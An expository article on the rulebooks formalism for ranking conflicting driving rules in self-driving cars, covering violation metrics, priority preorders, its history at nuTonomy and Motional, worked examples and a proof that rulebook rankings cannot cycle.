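# Rulebooks: a formalism for ranking driving rules by priority

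## The problem of conflicting driving rules and the origin of rulebooks

In the engineering of self-driving cars, a rulebook is a finite set of driving rules with an order of priority among them. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it. The rules and their priorities rank the outcomes, which gives a car a basis for choosing what to do when it cannot obey every rule.

The need for such a ranking comes up on ordinary streets. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, give an example from Singapore in which a car encounters a badly parked vehicle in its lane on a two-lane road divided by a solid double white line. Under item 221 of one official handbook, a driver passing a parked vehicle should leave a gap of one meter. Under item 52 of another, a driver may not cross a solid double white line. The car cannot pass and keep both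 rules unless its lane can hold two cars side by side with a meter between them, which takes 4.6 meters for cars 1.8 meters wide. It could stop and wait without breaking either rule, but then it may never reach its destination, which its designers also want it to do.

Each of the car's three options breaks at least one rule. If the designers had instructed the car only to satisfy all the rules, it would have no basis for choosing between trajectories (the car's possible paths over time). The instruction only separates trajectories that pass from those that fail, and every available one fails. Straying over the white line for two seconds would count the same as driving into the parked car.

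Writing better rules would solve only part of this problem. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) lists three reasons why a fully compliant trajectory may not exist: other road users break the rules, the specification is too restrictive, or its assumptions are wrong. Better drafting helps with the second and perhaps the third, but it doesn't stop other road users from breaking the rules. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, a company account of the method, gives the example of a jaywalking pedestrian who forces a car with a green light to stop.

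A car also has to respect more than traffic law. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the formalism, includes among the sources of a specification the limits of the car's computers (which may cap its speed), the need to look natural to other drivers, ethics, and the local driving culture. Nobody drafted all of these together, so there is no reason to expect them to be consistent.

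### Judging outcomes

Censi and colleagues chose to rank outcomes that an observer could measure from outside. They prescribe only "behavior" in the sense of the systems theorist Jan Willems, meaning what the car visibly does and what happens in the world, and leave its internal states and software unspecified. Two cars that make the same movements in the same traffic are therefore ranked equally, even if one runs on hand-written code and the other on a neural network. A requirement such as "the car should notice cyclists early" cannot go in a rulebook until someone restates it as an outcome, such as the distance the car keeps from cyclists.

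In the rulebooks formalism, a *realization* is one complete outcome. For a self-driving car, it contains the trajectories of all the agents in the environment, including the car. Many rules make no sense without the other agents. For example, the car's path alone doesn't show whether it kept a meter from a cyclist or who was at fault in a collision. When the other agents' movements don't matter to the point, it is simpler to speak of the car's trajectory.

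The second choice is more unusual. Censi and colleagues use no concept of infeasibility. In much of control engineering, a requirement acts as a constraint: a trajectory that breaks it is out of the running, and if every trajectory breaks it, the problem has no solution. A moving car can't accept that answer. One of the paper's own simulated cases makes this concrete. The planner, the software that chooses the trajectory, detects two vehicles that appear about 12 meters ahead, one in each lane, moving toward the car at 1 meter per second. The car is traveling at 9.5 meters per second, and the experimenters have limited its braking to 3.5 meters per second squared. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

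9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 meters.

When the gap ahead is shrinking and already too short for a car to stop, the car "must keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option," in the paper's words. Treating "no collisions" as a constraint leaves no acceptable trajectory to choose. A rule that measures how badly each trajectory violates "no collisions" still ranks them all, and can rank a slow collision as better than a fast one.

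*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* presents a planner that accepts violations only when no fully compliant trajectory exists. Because these violations are deliberate, under the framework a safety operator or an automated checker should approve the maneuver first. If approval fails, the car falls back on a maneuver that at least avoids a collision. That seems a sensible safeguard in the case of the parked car, but it doesn't help in the 12-meter case, where no maneuver avoids a collision under the stated braking limit. Rulebooks do without infeasibility, so the car has an answer in both cases, but nothing in the formalism marks when it begins to break rules on purpose. Anyone who wants a human or a checker to step in at that point has to add the check separately.

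### The vocabulary of orders

A rulebook orders rules by priority, and that order determines how outcomes are ranked. Neither order has to be a simple list from best to worst, and the terms for describing them come from order theory, a branch of mathematics.

Suppose a traveler wants a hotel that is cheap and close to the station, and considers one hotel at least as good as another when it costs no more and is no farther away. Every hotel is at least as good as itself, so the relation "at least as good as" is *reflexive*. The relation is also *transitive*, meaning that if one hotel is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. A relation with both properties is a *preorder*.

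| Hotel | Price | Distance from station |
|---|---|---|
| Aster | $80 | 2 km |
| Birch | $100 | 3 km |
| Cedar | $120 | 1 km |
| Dahlia | $80 | 2 km |

Aster is both cheaper and closer than Birch. Aster and Cedar are *incomparable* because one is cheaper, the other is closer, and the traveler has not said which matters more. Aster and Dahlia are tied, since each is at least as good as the other. A preorder allows both ties and incomparable pairs. If Dahlia closes down, no two different hotels are tied, and the ranking becomes a *partial order*. A *total order* has no ties or incomparable pairs, so one of any two different things always comes first, as with house numbers along a street.

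A rulebook ranks rules by priority. Censi and colleagues write r₁ ≤ r₂ when rule r₂ ranks at least as high as r₁. If r₂ ≤ r₁ also holds, the two rules have *equal rank*. If neither holds, they are incomparable. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a later paper, adopts this definition and likewise allows two rules to be equivalent, incomparable, or ranked one above the other.

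Equal rank differs from incomparability, although in both cases neither rule has priority over the other. Two rules have equal rank when someone has decided that they belong on the same level, as might be done for staying in the lane and keeping clear of parked cars. They are incomparable when no one has decided how they rank against each other. Any rule that outranks one of two equally ranked rules also outranks the other, but this need not hold for incomparable rules. In a seven-rule example from the 2019 paper, r₂ is incomparable with both r₁ and r₃, yet r₁ has priority over r₃.

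Censi and colleagues intentionally let a rulebook leave some priorities between rules unspecified. They cite the maxim that "good specifications specify little" and suggest that a public authority could set the few priorities it cares about and leave the others to manufacturers. If a planner needs a single complete ranking, the developers must first fill in the missing priorities.

A *lexicographic order* compares two things by the most important criterion first and turns to the next only to break a tie, as a dictionary does with the letters of words. In the usual Olympic medal table, for example, a country with ten golds and no silvers ranks above one with nine golds and thirty silvers. Censi and colleagues note that when a rulebook ranks every rule above or below every other, the ranking of outcomes is lexicographic, and that an older line of research, minimum-violation planning, already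 uses this order.

### From minimum-violation planning to rulebooks

That research emerged in 2013 in a group of papers on robots with instructions they cannot fully carry out. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) criticized existing methods for simply reporting failure when no control strategy met the whole specification. Their examples are a car that leaves its lane to get around a parked car and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot may disobey an order when a human life is in danger. They wrote each requirement in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "always stay in the right lane" or "eventually reach the base", and gave each one a reward. Their algorithm finds the motion with the largest total reward.

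Adding up points for each rule a motion keeps does not guarantee that the most important rule takes priority. Suppose avoiding a collision earns 5 points and two lesser rules earn 3 each. A motion that collides but keeps both lesser rules scores 6, while one that avoids the collision but breaks both scores 5. The designer can prevent this by making the top reward larger than the sum of all the lower ones, but has to check this again whenever someone adds a rule.

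Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, instead required the robot to reach its goal and searched for a motion that violates only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest time. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extended the approach to vehicles with continuous dynamics. They score a trajectory against a rule by finding the stretches that would have to be deleted for the rest to comply, then multiplying the total duration of those stretches by the rule's weight. If a car spends four seconds outside the right lane and the lane rule has weight 1, the score is 4. They sort the rules into groups by importance, add the scores within each group, and compare trajectories lexicographically, group by group. Travel time breaks ties. They tested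 the algorithm in simulation and implemented it on an autonomous vehicle system for on-demand urban rides.

Most of what a rulebook does is already in the scheme of Reyes Castro and colleagues, which the 2019 formalism loosened. Any function that gives an outcome a non-negative number can now measure violation, which previously had to be a weighted duration. The groups of rules no longer have to form a single sequence, since a preorder allows some rules to be unranked against each other. Reaching the goal, which Reyes Castro and colleagues treated as a fixed requirement and assumed to be possible, becomes one more consideration. In the illustrative hierarchy of Censi and colleagues, human safety is at the top and progress toward the goal is near the bottom.

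Emilio Frazzoli links the two bodies of work as an author of all three of these papers and of the 2019 one. In 2013, while he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he and Karl Iagnemma founded nuTonomy. According to MIT's *Autonomous-vehicle startup nuTonomy, co-founded by LIDS alum and faculty member Emilio Frazzoli*, the company began raising venture capital in 2015 to develop fleets of driverless taxis. The car-parts maker Delphi announced the terms of its purchase of nuTonomy on October 24, 2017. Delphi (2017) reported that the deal closed on November 21 and that Delphi would split in two on December 4, with the self-driving business going to the half called Aptiv.

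Andrea Censi, Konstantin Slutsky, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Dmitry Yershov, Scott Pendleton, James Fu and Frazzoli wrote the rulebooks paper as employees of "nuTonomy, an Aptiv company". Censi (2019) presented the approach in a talk of the same title on February 25, 2019, and the publications list on Motional's website dates the paper to May 1 of that year.

Work on rulebooks continued at Motional, an equally owned joint venture of Hyundai Motor Group and Aptiv. The two companies agreed to form it in September 2019, as Do (2020) reported in *Hyundai Motor and Aptiv christen autonomous driving JV 'Motional'*. According to Motional (2020), the venture was formed in March 2020 and announced its name on August 11, with Iagnemma as chief executive. Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021) wrote *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* as Motional employees. Anne Collin later told VentureFizz,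 a site about technology companies, that Motional had a Rulebooks team, whose job was to turn vague or conflicting traffic laws and notions of good driving into formal rules and to assess the car against them. Wongpiromsarn has since moved to a university post, and Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* describes her more recent research on robots whose rules conflict.

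It is less clear how closely the published formalism matches what ran on the cars. Censi and colleagues outline the method, from writing the rules to planning with them, and write that "in a nutshell" this is how the nuTonomy cars work. They report that their production code has about 15 rules, for driving in a limited area, and estimate that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rarely needed ones such as not scaring farm animals. But they qualify this in a footnote on the first page, where they write that the functionality described does not necessarily represent nuTonomy's or Aptiv's products, that the scenarios are simplified, and that the example specifications illustrate the philosophy but are not the specification in use. They also note that they leave out the extensive verification that safety-critical rules need. Although the published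 examples are good evidence of how the method works, they are therefore weak evidence of what a nuTonomy car would have done on a given street.

They are even weaker evidence about Motional's cars today. In *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models*, Major (2025) describes a system that the company has rebuilt around large machine-learning models with separate "safety backstops", and does not mention rulebooks. Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*, calls Motional a unit of Hyundai Motor Group. The company began carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel on December 2, 2026.

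## Rules as measures of violation

A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives each realization a non-negative number, its degree of violation. Censi and colleagues write it as

r : Ξ → ℝ₊,

where Ξ is the set of all realizations and ℝ₊ the non-negative real numbers. If r(x) = 0, realization x fully complies with the rule. If r(x) < r(y), then y violates the rule more than x does. The definition puts no other condition on the function. The particular quantity a rule measures is its *violation metric*, and most of the work of writing a rule lies in choosing one.

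Censi and colleagues illustrate the choice with a speed limit of 45 km/h. A yes-or-no version gives 0 to a trajectory that stays below the limit and 1 to any other. They consider it better to measure how long the car is above the limit. They also offer a version that multiplies this time by the difference between the car's top speed and the limit. Suppose a car can overtake a tractor on either of two trajectories, both of which break the limit. On the gentle one it drives at 50 km/h for ten seconds, and on the fast one at 75 km/h for three.

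| Version of the rule | Gentle | Fast | Less violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1 | Tied |
| Time over the limit | 10 | 3 | Fast |
| Time × excess speed | 10 × 5 = 50 | 3 × 30 = 90 | Gentle |

The three versions agree on which trajectories comply, but they rank these two differently, and each has side effects. Under the yes-or-no version, a car that has exceeded the limit for an instant gains nothing by slowing down. Measuring time alone can reward driving faster, because a faster car finishes overtaking sooner. The multiplied version applies the top speed to the whole interval, so a car that touches 75 km/h for an instant and spends the rest of its ten seconds at 46 km/h scores 300, the same as if it had driven at 75 throughout.

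Later papers use other measures. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* squares the excess speed at each moment, averages the squares over the trajectory and takes the square root, so a peak counts only for as long as it lasts. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving systems, uses the square of the largest excess, regardless of how long it lasts.

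### What the car should do once it must break a rule

Yes-or-no rules would be enough if cars could always comply with them. Because cars sometimes can't, Censi and colleagues ask designers to think hardest about what a car should do when it has to break a rule.

For collisions with people, the violation is the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone can still reduce the violation by braking. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts the violation to a quarter. If a car strikes a 70-kilogram pedestrian and carries them along at its own speed, the pedestrian gains 3,500 joules at 10 meters per second and 875 joules at 5.

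Choosing this metric also settles an ethical question that "minimize harm" leaves open. Suppose the car must hit either one such person at 10 meters per second or two at 6. The total energy is 3,500 joules for the one person and 2,520 for the two, so by this metric hitting two people is less bad. Counting the people hit would reverse the ranking.

For clearance, Censi and colleagues measure the shortfall below a required distance:

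κ(x) = max(0, C₀ − l),

where C₀ is the required distance and l is the smallest sideways gap between the car's trajectory and a stationary vehicle. If C₀ is 1 meter, a gap of 0.7 meters scores 0.3 and a gap of 0.2 meters scores 0.8. Gaps of 1.2 and 3 meters both score zero, so the car earns nothing by leaving extra room.

When the car is too close to other vehicles more than once, the designer also has to decide how to combine the shortfalls. Chang and colleagues use the largest shortfall, but they also tried the sum. If one trajectory falls 0.6 meters short once and another falls 0.2 meters short five times, the second is better by the largest shortfall (0.2 against 0.6) and the first is better by the sum (0.6 against 1.0). They tested such changes on 1,682 pairs of trajectories, a dataset that Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) built at Motional for *The Reasonable Crowd*. Switching to the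 sum changed which trajectory ranked higher in only six pairs, but 69 rankings changed when the rule about staying on the correct side of the road checked the car's center instead of its whole outline.

A metric can also stop distinguishing between violations beyond a certain point. For the rule about staying within the drivable area, Chang and colleagues measure how much of the car's area lies outside it and add the square of the car's distance from it. Without the distance term, a car entirely off the road would get the same score at one meter away as at fifty, so the rule would not favor moving back toward the road.

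### Why units need no calibration

These metrics come in seconds, joules and meters. Adding them up would require conversion factors, but a rulebook needs none for rules that are kept separate. To rank trajectories x and y, it uses each rule r only to check whether r(x) is smaller than, equal to or larger than r(y), so it never compares the values of different rules.

Suppose the designer replaces r with f(r), where f is a strictly increasing function, meaning that a < b always gives f(a) < f(b). Then

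r(x) < r(y) exactly when f(r(x)) < f(r(y)),

and equal values stay equal. Every comparison comes out as before, so the ranking of trajectories is unchanged, whatever the priorities. The designer can record speeding in milliseconds instead of seconds, square it, or take the logarithm of 1 + r. All of these also keep zero at zero, so zero still means full compliance.

The function has to be *strictly* increasing. Rounding times down to whole seconds would tie 3.2 seconds with 3.9 and leave the decision to lower-ranked rules. The yes-or-no speed rule is an extreme case of this, because it replaces every positive value of the time rule with 1.

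The function must also apply to the rule's final value, not to its parts. For a collision with one person, impact speed and energy give the same ranking, since energy rises with speed. But they can give different rankings when the rule adds up values for several people. Hitting two people at 6 meters per second is worse than hitting one at 10 by total speed (12 against 10), but better by total energy (2,520 joules against 3,500).

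Designers don't have to worry about units, but they do have to get the thresholds right, because changing a threshold can change how a rule ranks outcomes. For example, raising C₀ from 1 meter to 1.5 meters separates gaps of 1.1 and 1.4 meters, which previously tied at zero. Rescaling the old scores could not separate them.

Units matter again when designers combine several rules into one number or average a rule over uncertain outcomes. They also matter when *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* compares two trajectories that violate equally ranked rules, because it uses each trajectory's largest score on any of those rules. This can mean comparing a lane-keeping score of 0.35 with a speeding score of 0.4, so the result can depend on how the paper scales each score to lie between 0 and 1.

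### Formulas, logic and learning

A designer can also derive a rule from a requirement in temporal logic. *Signal temporal logic*, a version that handles quantities such as speed and distance, has a standard way of turning a requirement into a number, called its *robustness*. For "the speed always stays below 45 km/h", the robustness is the smallest value of 45 minus the speed along the trajectory. It is 5 for a car whose top speed is 40 km/h, −5 for the gentle overtaking trajectory and −30 for the fast one. For "the car eventually reaches its destination", the robustness is the largest value instead of the smallest, since arriving once is enough. Negative robustness means violation, so max(0, −robustness) is a valid rule. It gives the three speed trajectories scores of 0, 5 and 30.

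This conversion is automatic, but for an "always" requirement it measures only the worst moment. Ten minutes at 74 km/h would rank better than one second at 75. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* therefore states its rules in a similar logic but defines the metrics separately, in stages. Its pedestrian rule requires the car to keep a distance that grows with its speed. The metric squares the shortfall at each moment, takes the worst moment for each pedestrian, averages over the pedestrians and takes the square root.

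Hand-written formulas can also be wrong. As printed, that paper's comfort rule subtracts the car's acceleration from the permitted maximum, so a gentle ride would have a positive violation and a violent ride would have a violation of zero. Presumably the maximum should be subtracted from the acceleration.

Censi and colleagues also let designers learn a violation metric from data, as does *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026). One technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from recorded driving what the drivers were trying to achieve. Another is to ask people which of two simulated drives they prefer. Helou and colleagues, who wrote their own 14 rules by hand, note that recordings are more realistic but hard to obtain for rare or dangerous situations. Simulations can cover those situations, but comfort and speed are difficult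 to judge from them. This is a particular drawback for rulebooks because Censi and colleagues want formulas for the safety rules at the top of the hierarchy and learning for some of the rules at the bottom, which include comfort.

A more modest option is to keep the formula and learn only its threshold. Chang and colleagues start with the highest-ranked rule and work down, trying several values for each threshold and keeping the one that agrees best with human preferences.

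### Learned rules below safety rules

Censi and colleagues suggest learning the clearance threshold C₀ so that a car can adapt to local driving habits. They argue that, with the safety rules still ranked highest, it can do so "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data."

Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower version of this claim in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, which studies ships and other robots that rank outcomes in the same way. They show that adding metrics below an existing set preserves every strict preference from that set. The added metrics only break ties between actions that are equal on every metric above. A good score on a learned rule therefore can't make up for even a small loss on a safety rule.

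How much this protects people depends on how often the safety rules tie. Suppose the top rule measures the energy transferred to people, and a car can pass a cyclist with a gap of either 5 centimeters or 1.5 meters. Both trajectories score zero if the car hits nobody. If bad data have also pushed the learned C₀ down to zero, the clearance rule ties as well, and a rule that prefers short paths favors the closer pass. That pass satisfies the top rule, though most cyclists would consider it unsafe. Such ties are normal because most available trajectories in ordinary driving hurt nobody, so the learned rules usually determine how the car drives.

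Learned rules can also affect safety later on. A planner evaluates trajectories over a limited time, so a learned rule can select one that is harmless within that time but leaves the car unable to avoid the cyclist if the cyclist swerves a moment afterward.

Designers can reduce the problem by putting a minimum clearance with a fixed threshold among the top rules. But if they set the threshold too high, the learned rules have almost no effect. On a narrow street where every trajectory violates a three-meter clearance rule, one more millimeter of clearance would outweigh all the learned rules. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the top rules are chosen, and it requires every learned rule to rank strictly below them and the planner to follow the order exactly.

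### A catalogue of 25 implemented rules

The choices look less tidy in working software. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) lists all 25 rules used to evaluate a planner. Most of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and they describe the work as research that does not represent any production system. The rules occupy nine priority levels on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest. A strictness factor of 1.25 tightens many of the thresholds, and the values below include it.

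| Level | Rule | When a trajectory violates it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Collision with pedestrians and cyclists | Gap below 0.625 m |
| 10 | Passing a cyclist | Gap below 2.5 m at 10 m/s, more at higher speeds |
| 8 | Stop sign | Faster than 0.5 m/s within 5 m of the sign |
| 7 | Traffic light | Faster than 1 m/s within 15 m of a red light |
| 3 | Speed limit | More than 0.8 m/s over the limit |
| 3 | Following distance | Under 2.5 s behind the vehicle ahead, or under 3.75 s from a collision |
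| 3 | Lateral clearance | Gap below 1.25 m |
| 2 | Route adherence | Over 4 m from the logged human's position, or over 0.4 radians (23°) off their heading |
| 1 | Yielding | Apparent conflict with cross traffic |
| 1 | Turn signal; lane selection | Never |
| 0 | Path tracking | Over 2.4 m from the logged human's position |
| 0 | Longitudinal comfort | Braking harder than 2.4 m/s² |

The evaluator checks each rule ten times per second, records only whether it is violated, and reports the percentage of time steps without a violation. Like the time version of the speed rule, this measures duration and ignores severity. A car that waits 60 centimeters from a pedestrian for two seconds violates the collision rule at 20 time steps, while a car that hits a pedestrian and is clear of them half a second later violates it at about five. The collision therefore scores better on this measure alone,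 but would score worse on a measure based on kinetic energy.

Some conditions also classify lawful driving as a violation. A car violates the stop-sign rule, as written, whenever it moves faster than 0.5 meters per second within 5 meters of the sign, even if it is braking to a proper stop.

The percentages are easy to misread because steps where a rule doesn't apply count as compliant. A test scenario has about 187 steps, so a car that passes one stop sign and violates the rule at all ten steps where it applies still scores 94.7 percent. The percentages work for comparing two cars over the same number of steps, since they fall steadily as violations rise, but they are a poor measure of how safe either car is. Hajieghrary and colleagues make the same distinction.

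They also report that the recorded human drivers satisfied the lateral clearance rule at only 55 percent of steps. They attribute this largely to averaging over all steps, but that averaging can only raise a score. More likely, people often drive with less than 1.25 meters of clearance.

Two of the 25 rules, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that no trajectory can violate. Deleting them would not change the ranking, because they give every trajectory a violation score of zero. But they make the catalogue look more complete than it is, and each adds a perfect score to any average over the rules. Placeholders can't be identified from the results alone, because a working rule can also get a perfect score. The rule against "elephant racing", in which two vehicles drive side by side at similar speeds on a fast road, scored 100 percent in all 150 test scenarios because the situation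 never led to a violation.

The route-adherence and path-tracking rules measure only how closely the car follows the path a human driver took in the recorded data. Replaying the recording scores 100 percent on both, however well or badly that person drove. A car that makes the same movements one lane over, 3.5 meters to the side, violates the path-tracking rule at every step. Hajieghrary and colleagues keep the two rules for diagnosis and recommend reporting them separately from safety and legal compliance. Route adherence (level 2) outranks yielding to cross traffic (level 1), so a planner that strictly followed these priorities would stay near the recorded path even when that meant failing to yield, as long as it broke no higher-ranked rule.

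## How a rulebook ranks two trajectories

Formally, a rulebook has two parts, written together as ⟨R, ≤⟩. R contains the rules, of which there are finitely many, and the preorder ≤ gives their priorities. r₁ ≤ r₂ means that r₂ ranks at least as high as r₁. If r₂ ≤ r₁ does not also hold, r₂ has strictly higher priority, written r₂ > r₁. The definition contains no weights, so a designer doesn't have to state how much more one rule matters than another.

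Censi and colleagues draw a rulebook as a directed graph whose nodes are rules, with the most important at the top. An arrow from r to r′ means r ≤ r′. One rule has strictly higher priority than another if a path of arrows leads from the second to the first and none leads back. Two rules have equal rank if there are paths both ways, and are incomparable if there is no path either way. In the paper's seven-rule example, r₃ and r₄ have equal rank. Both are below r₁ and above r₆, and neither is comparable with r₂, r₅ or r₇. Both r₁ and r₂ are above r₅.

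The direction of the arrows is easy to get wrong. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* describes an arrow as starting at the higher-priority rule, but its formula, r₁ ≤ r₂, means the opposite. The formula agrees with the 2019 paper.

Only rules of equal rank form loops in the graph. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) points out that merging each group of equally ranked rules into a single node gives a partial order on the groups.

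### The comparison test

Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a rule of strictly higher priority on which x does better. In symbols,

x ≲ y if, for every r in R with r(x) > r(y), there is an r′ in R with r′ > r and r′(x) < r′(y).

An improvement on one rule, however small, makes up for losses of any size on every rule below it, but not for a loss on a rule of equal rank or an incomparable rule.

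The notation runs in opposite directions for rules and trajectories. In r₁ ≤ r₂, the second rule is more important, but in x ≲ y, the first trajectory is better because it violates the rules less. Checking both x ≲ y and y ≲ x gives one of four results.

| x ≲ y | y ≲ x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | x is strictly better (x < y) |
| No | Yes | y is strictly better (y < x) |
| Yes | Yes | x and y tie |
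| No | No | x and y are incomparable |

By hand, it is quicker to work from the top of the rulebook:

1. List the rules on which the two trajectories have different violations. If there are none, the trajectories tie.
2. Cross out every listed rule that ranks strictly below another listed rule.
3. Check the rules that are left. If one trajectory does better on all of them, it is strictly better. If each does better on at least one, the two are incomparable.

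This gives the same answer as the formal test. No listed rule ranks above a remaining rule, so nothing can make up for a loss on a remaining rule. Every crossed-out rule ranks below at least one remaining rule, so a trajectory that does better on all the remaining rules makes up for any losses on the crossed-out ones.

### The overtaking example

Censi and colleagues apply the test to a car with an obstacle on its route and four possible trajectories. On trajectory a, the obstacle blocks the car. On b, the car stays in its lane and passes too close to the obstacle. On c and d, it crosses the lane boundary and leaves enough room, but d is longer than c. The four rules cover blockage (β), clearance (κ), lane keeping (λ) and path length (α). To keep the example simple, the first three are yes-or-no rules.

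| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage β | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearance κ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping λ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Path length α | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |

Blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Clearance and lane keeping are in between, and the rulebook does not rank them against each other. In symbols, α < κ < β and α < λ < β. The procedure gives these results for the six pairs:

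| Pair | Rules that differ | Rules left after step 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | β, α | β favors b | b is better |
| a, c | β, κ, λ, α | β favors c | c is better |
| a, d | β, κ, λ, α | β favors d | d is better |
| b, c | κ, λ, α | κ favors c, λ favors b | Incomparable |
| b, d | κ, λ, α | κ favors d, λ favors b | Incomparable |
| c, d | α | α favors c | c is better |

Trajectories b and d are both better than a, and c is better than d, while b is incomparable with both c and d. Trajectory b is shorter than c, but path length ranks below clearance, so a shorter path can't make up for passing too close.

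Trajectories b and c are both optimal here because no available trajectory is strictly better than either. Trajectory d is not optimal because c is better than d, although b is not. Ranking clearance and lane keeping against each other would decide between b and c.

The example also shows why incomparable trajectories should not count as tied. If b tied with both c and d, then c and d would have to tie with each other, but c is better than d. A planner that gave incomparable trajectories the same score would therefore contradict the rulebook.

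The yes-or-no values make the ranking simpler than it would normally be. Suppose instead that the rules measure distances and the required clearance is 1 meter. Trajectory c crosses the lane boundary by 0.5 meters and leaves a gap of 0.9 meters, while d crosses by 0.8 meters and leaves 1.2 meters. Then c does better on lane keeping and d does better on clearance, so they are incomparable, and b, c and d are all optimal. Path length decided between c and d earlier only because the yes-or-no values tied them on every higher-priority rule. More detailed metrics produce fewer ties, so they can leave more trajectories incomparable unless the designer also adds the missing priorities.

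### Why preferences cannot cycle

A ranking is of little use to a planner if x is better than y, y is better than z, and z is better than x. Combining sensible preferences by priority can produce such a cycle. *Preference Queries*, a work on choosing database records, notes that giving one transitive preference priority over another does not always produce a transitive result.

For example, suppose a designer puts clearance above path length, but treats gaps that differ by less than 10 centimeters as equal. All three of these trajectories fall short of the required clearance:

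| Trajectory | Gap | Length |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.90 m | 50 m |
| y | 0.96 m | 51 m |
| z | 1.02 m | 52 m |

The gaps of x and y count as equal, so the shorter trajectory, x, is better. For the same reason, y is better than z. But the gaps of x and z differ by 12 centimeters, so z is better than x. A planner that kept switching to a better trajectory would cycle through the three forever.

A rulebook can't express this tolerance, because two trajectories tie on a rule only if the rule assigns them equal numbers. A designer who wants to ignore small differences can instead round each gap to the nearest 10 centimeters. The gaps become 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 meters, so y ranks first, z second and x last, with no cycle.

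To show that no rulebook can produce a cycle, we only need to prove that ≲ is a preorder on trajectories. It is reflexive because no trajectory does worse than itself on any rule. For transitivity, suppose that x ≲ y and y ≲ z, and let r be any rule on which x does worse than z. We have to find a rule ranked strictly above r on which x does better than z.

Since r(x) > r(z), either x does worse than y on r, or y does worse than z on r, or both. In each case, the comparison test guarantees a rule r₁ > r on which x does better than y or y does better than z. Suppose x does better than y on r₁ (the argument for the other case is the same). If y does at least as well as z on r₁, then x does better than z on r₁, and the search is over. Otherwise, y does worse than z on r₁, so y ≲ z guarantees a rule r₂ > r₁ on which y does better than z. If x does at least as well as y on r₂, then x does better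 than z on r₂, and the search is over. Otherwise, x ≲ y guarantees a rule r₃ > r₂ on which x does better than y, and so on.

The search climbs through a chain of rules,

r < r₁ < r₂ < r₃ < …,

in which each has strictly higher priority than the one before, so no rule appears twice. A rulebook has finitely many rules, so the chain must end, and it can end only at a rule on which x does better than z. That rule ranks strictly above r, as the test requires.

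The published proof by Censi and colleagues uses the same chain but has a small gap. It relies on a lemma that gives a rule ranked *at least as high* as r, but the test requires a strictly higher one. Starting the chain at r₁, as above, closes the gap.

With infinitely many rules, the chain might never end and the result can fail. Suppose the rules are r₀ < r₁ < r₂ < … without end, and three trajectories have these violations:

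| Rule | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₁, r₃, r₅, … | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| r₂, r₄, r₆, … | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whenever x does worse than y on a rule, it does better on the next rule up, so x ≲ y. For the same reason, y ≲ z. But x and z differ only on r₀, where z does better, so x ≲ z is false. The definition of a rulebook excludes this failure of transitivity by requiring a finite set of rules.

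Transitivity rules out cycles of any length. If x is better than y, y is better than z and z is at least as good as x, then y ≲ z and z ≲ x give y ≲ x, which contradicts x being strictly better than y. The same reasoning works for longer cycles. Any finite, non-empty set of available trajectories therefore has at least one optimal member. A planner that keeps moving to a strictly better trajectory never returns to one it has left, so it must eventually stop at an optimal one.

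*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* derives a further property of optimal trajectories. In the simple case without uncertainty, if another trajectory does better than an optimal one on a rule r, the optimal one must do better on some rule that does not rank below r. Otherwise, the other trajectory's advantage on r would make up for all its losses, and that trajectory would be strictly better. An engineer can use this property to explain a choice. If someone asks why the car took b when c leaves more room, the engineer can answer that b keeps to its lane and that lane keeping does not rank below clearance.

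### When two trajectories tie

Two trajectories tie if and only if they have the same violation on every rule. If they are equal on every rule, each is at least as good as the other, so they tie. If they differ on at least one rule, then at least one rule is left after step 2 of the procedure, because the rulebook is finite. The trajectory that does worse on that rule does not do better on any higher rule, so it is not at least as good as the other, and the two don't tie.

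If two trajectories differ on any rule, one is better than the other or the two are incomparable. Exact ties are therefore unusual when rules measure quantities such as meters or seconds.

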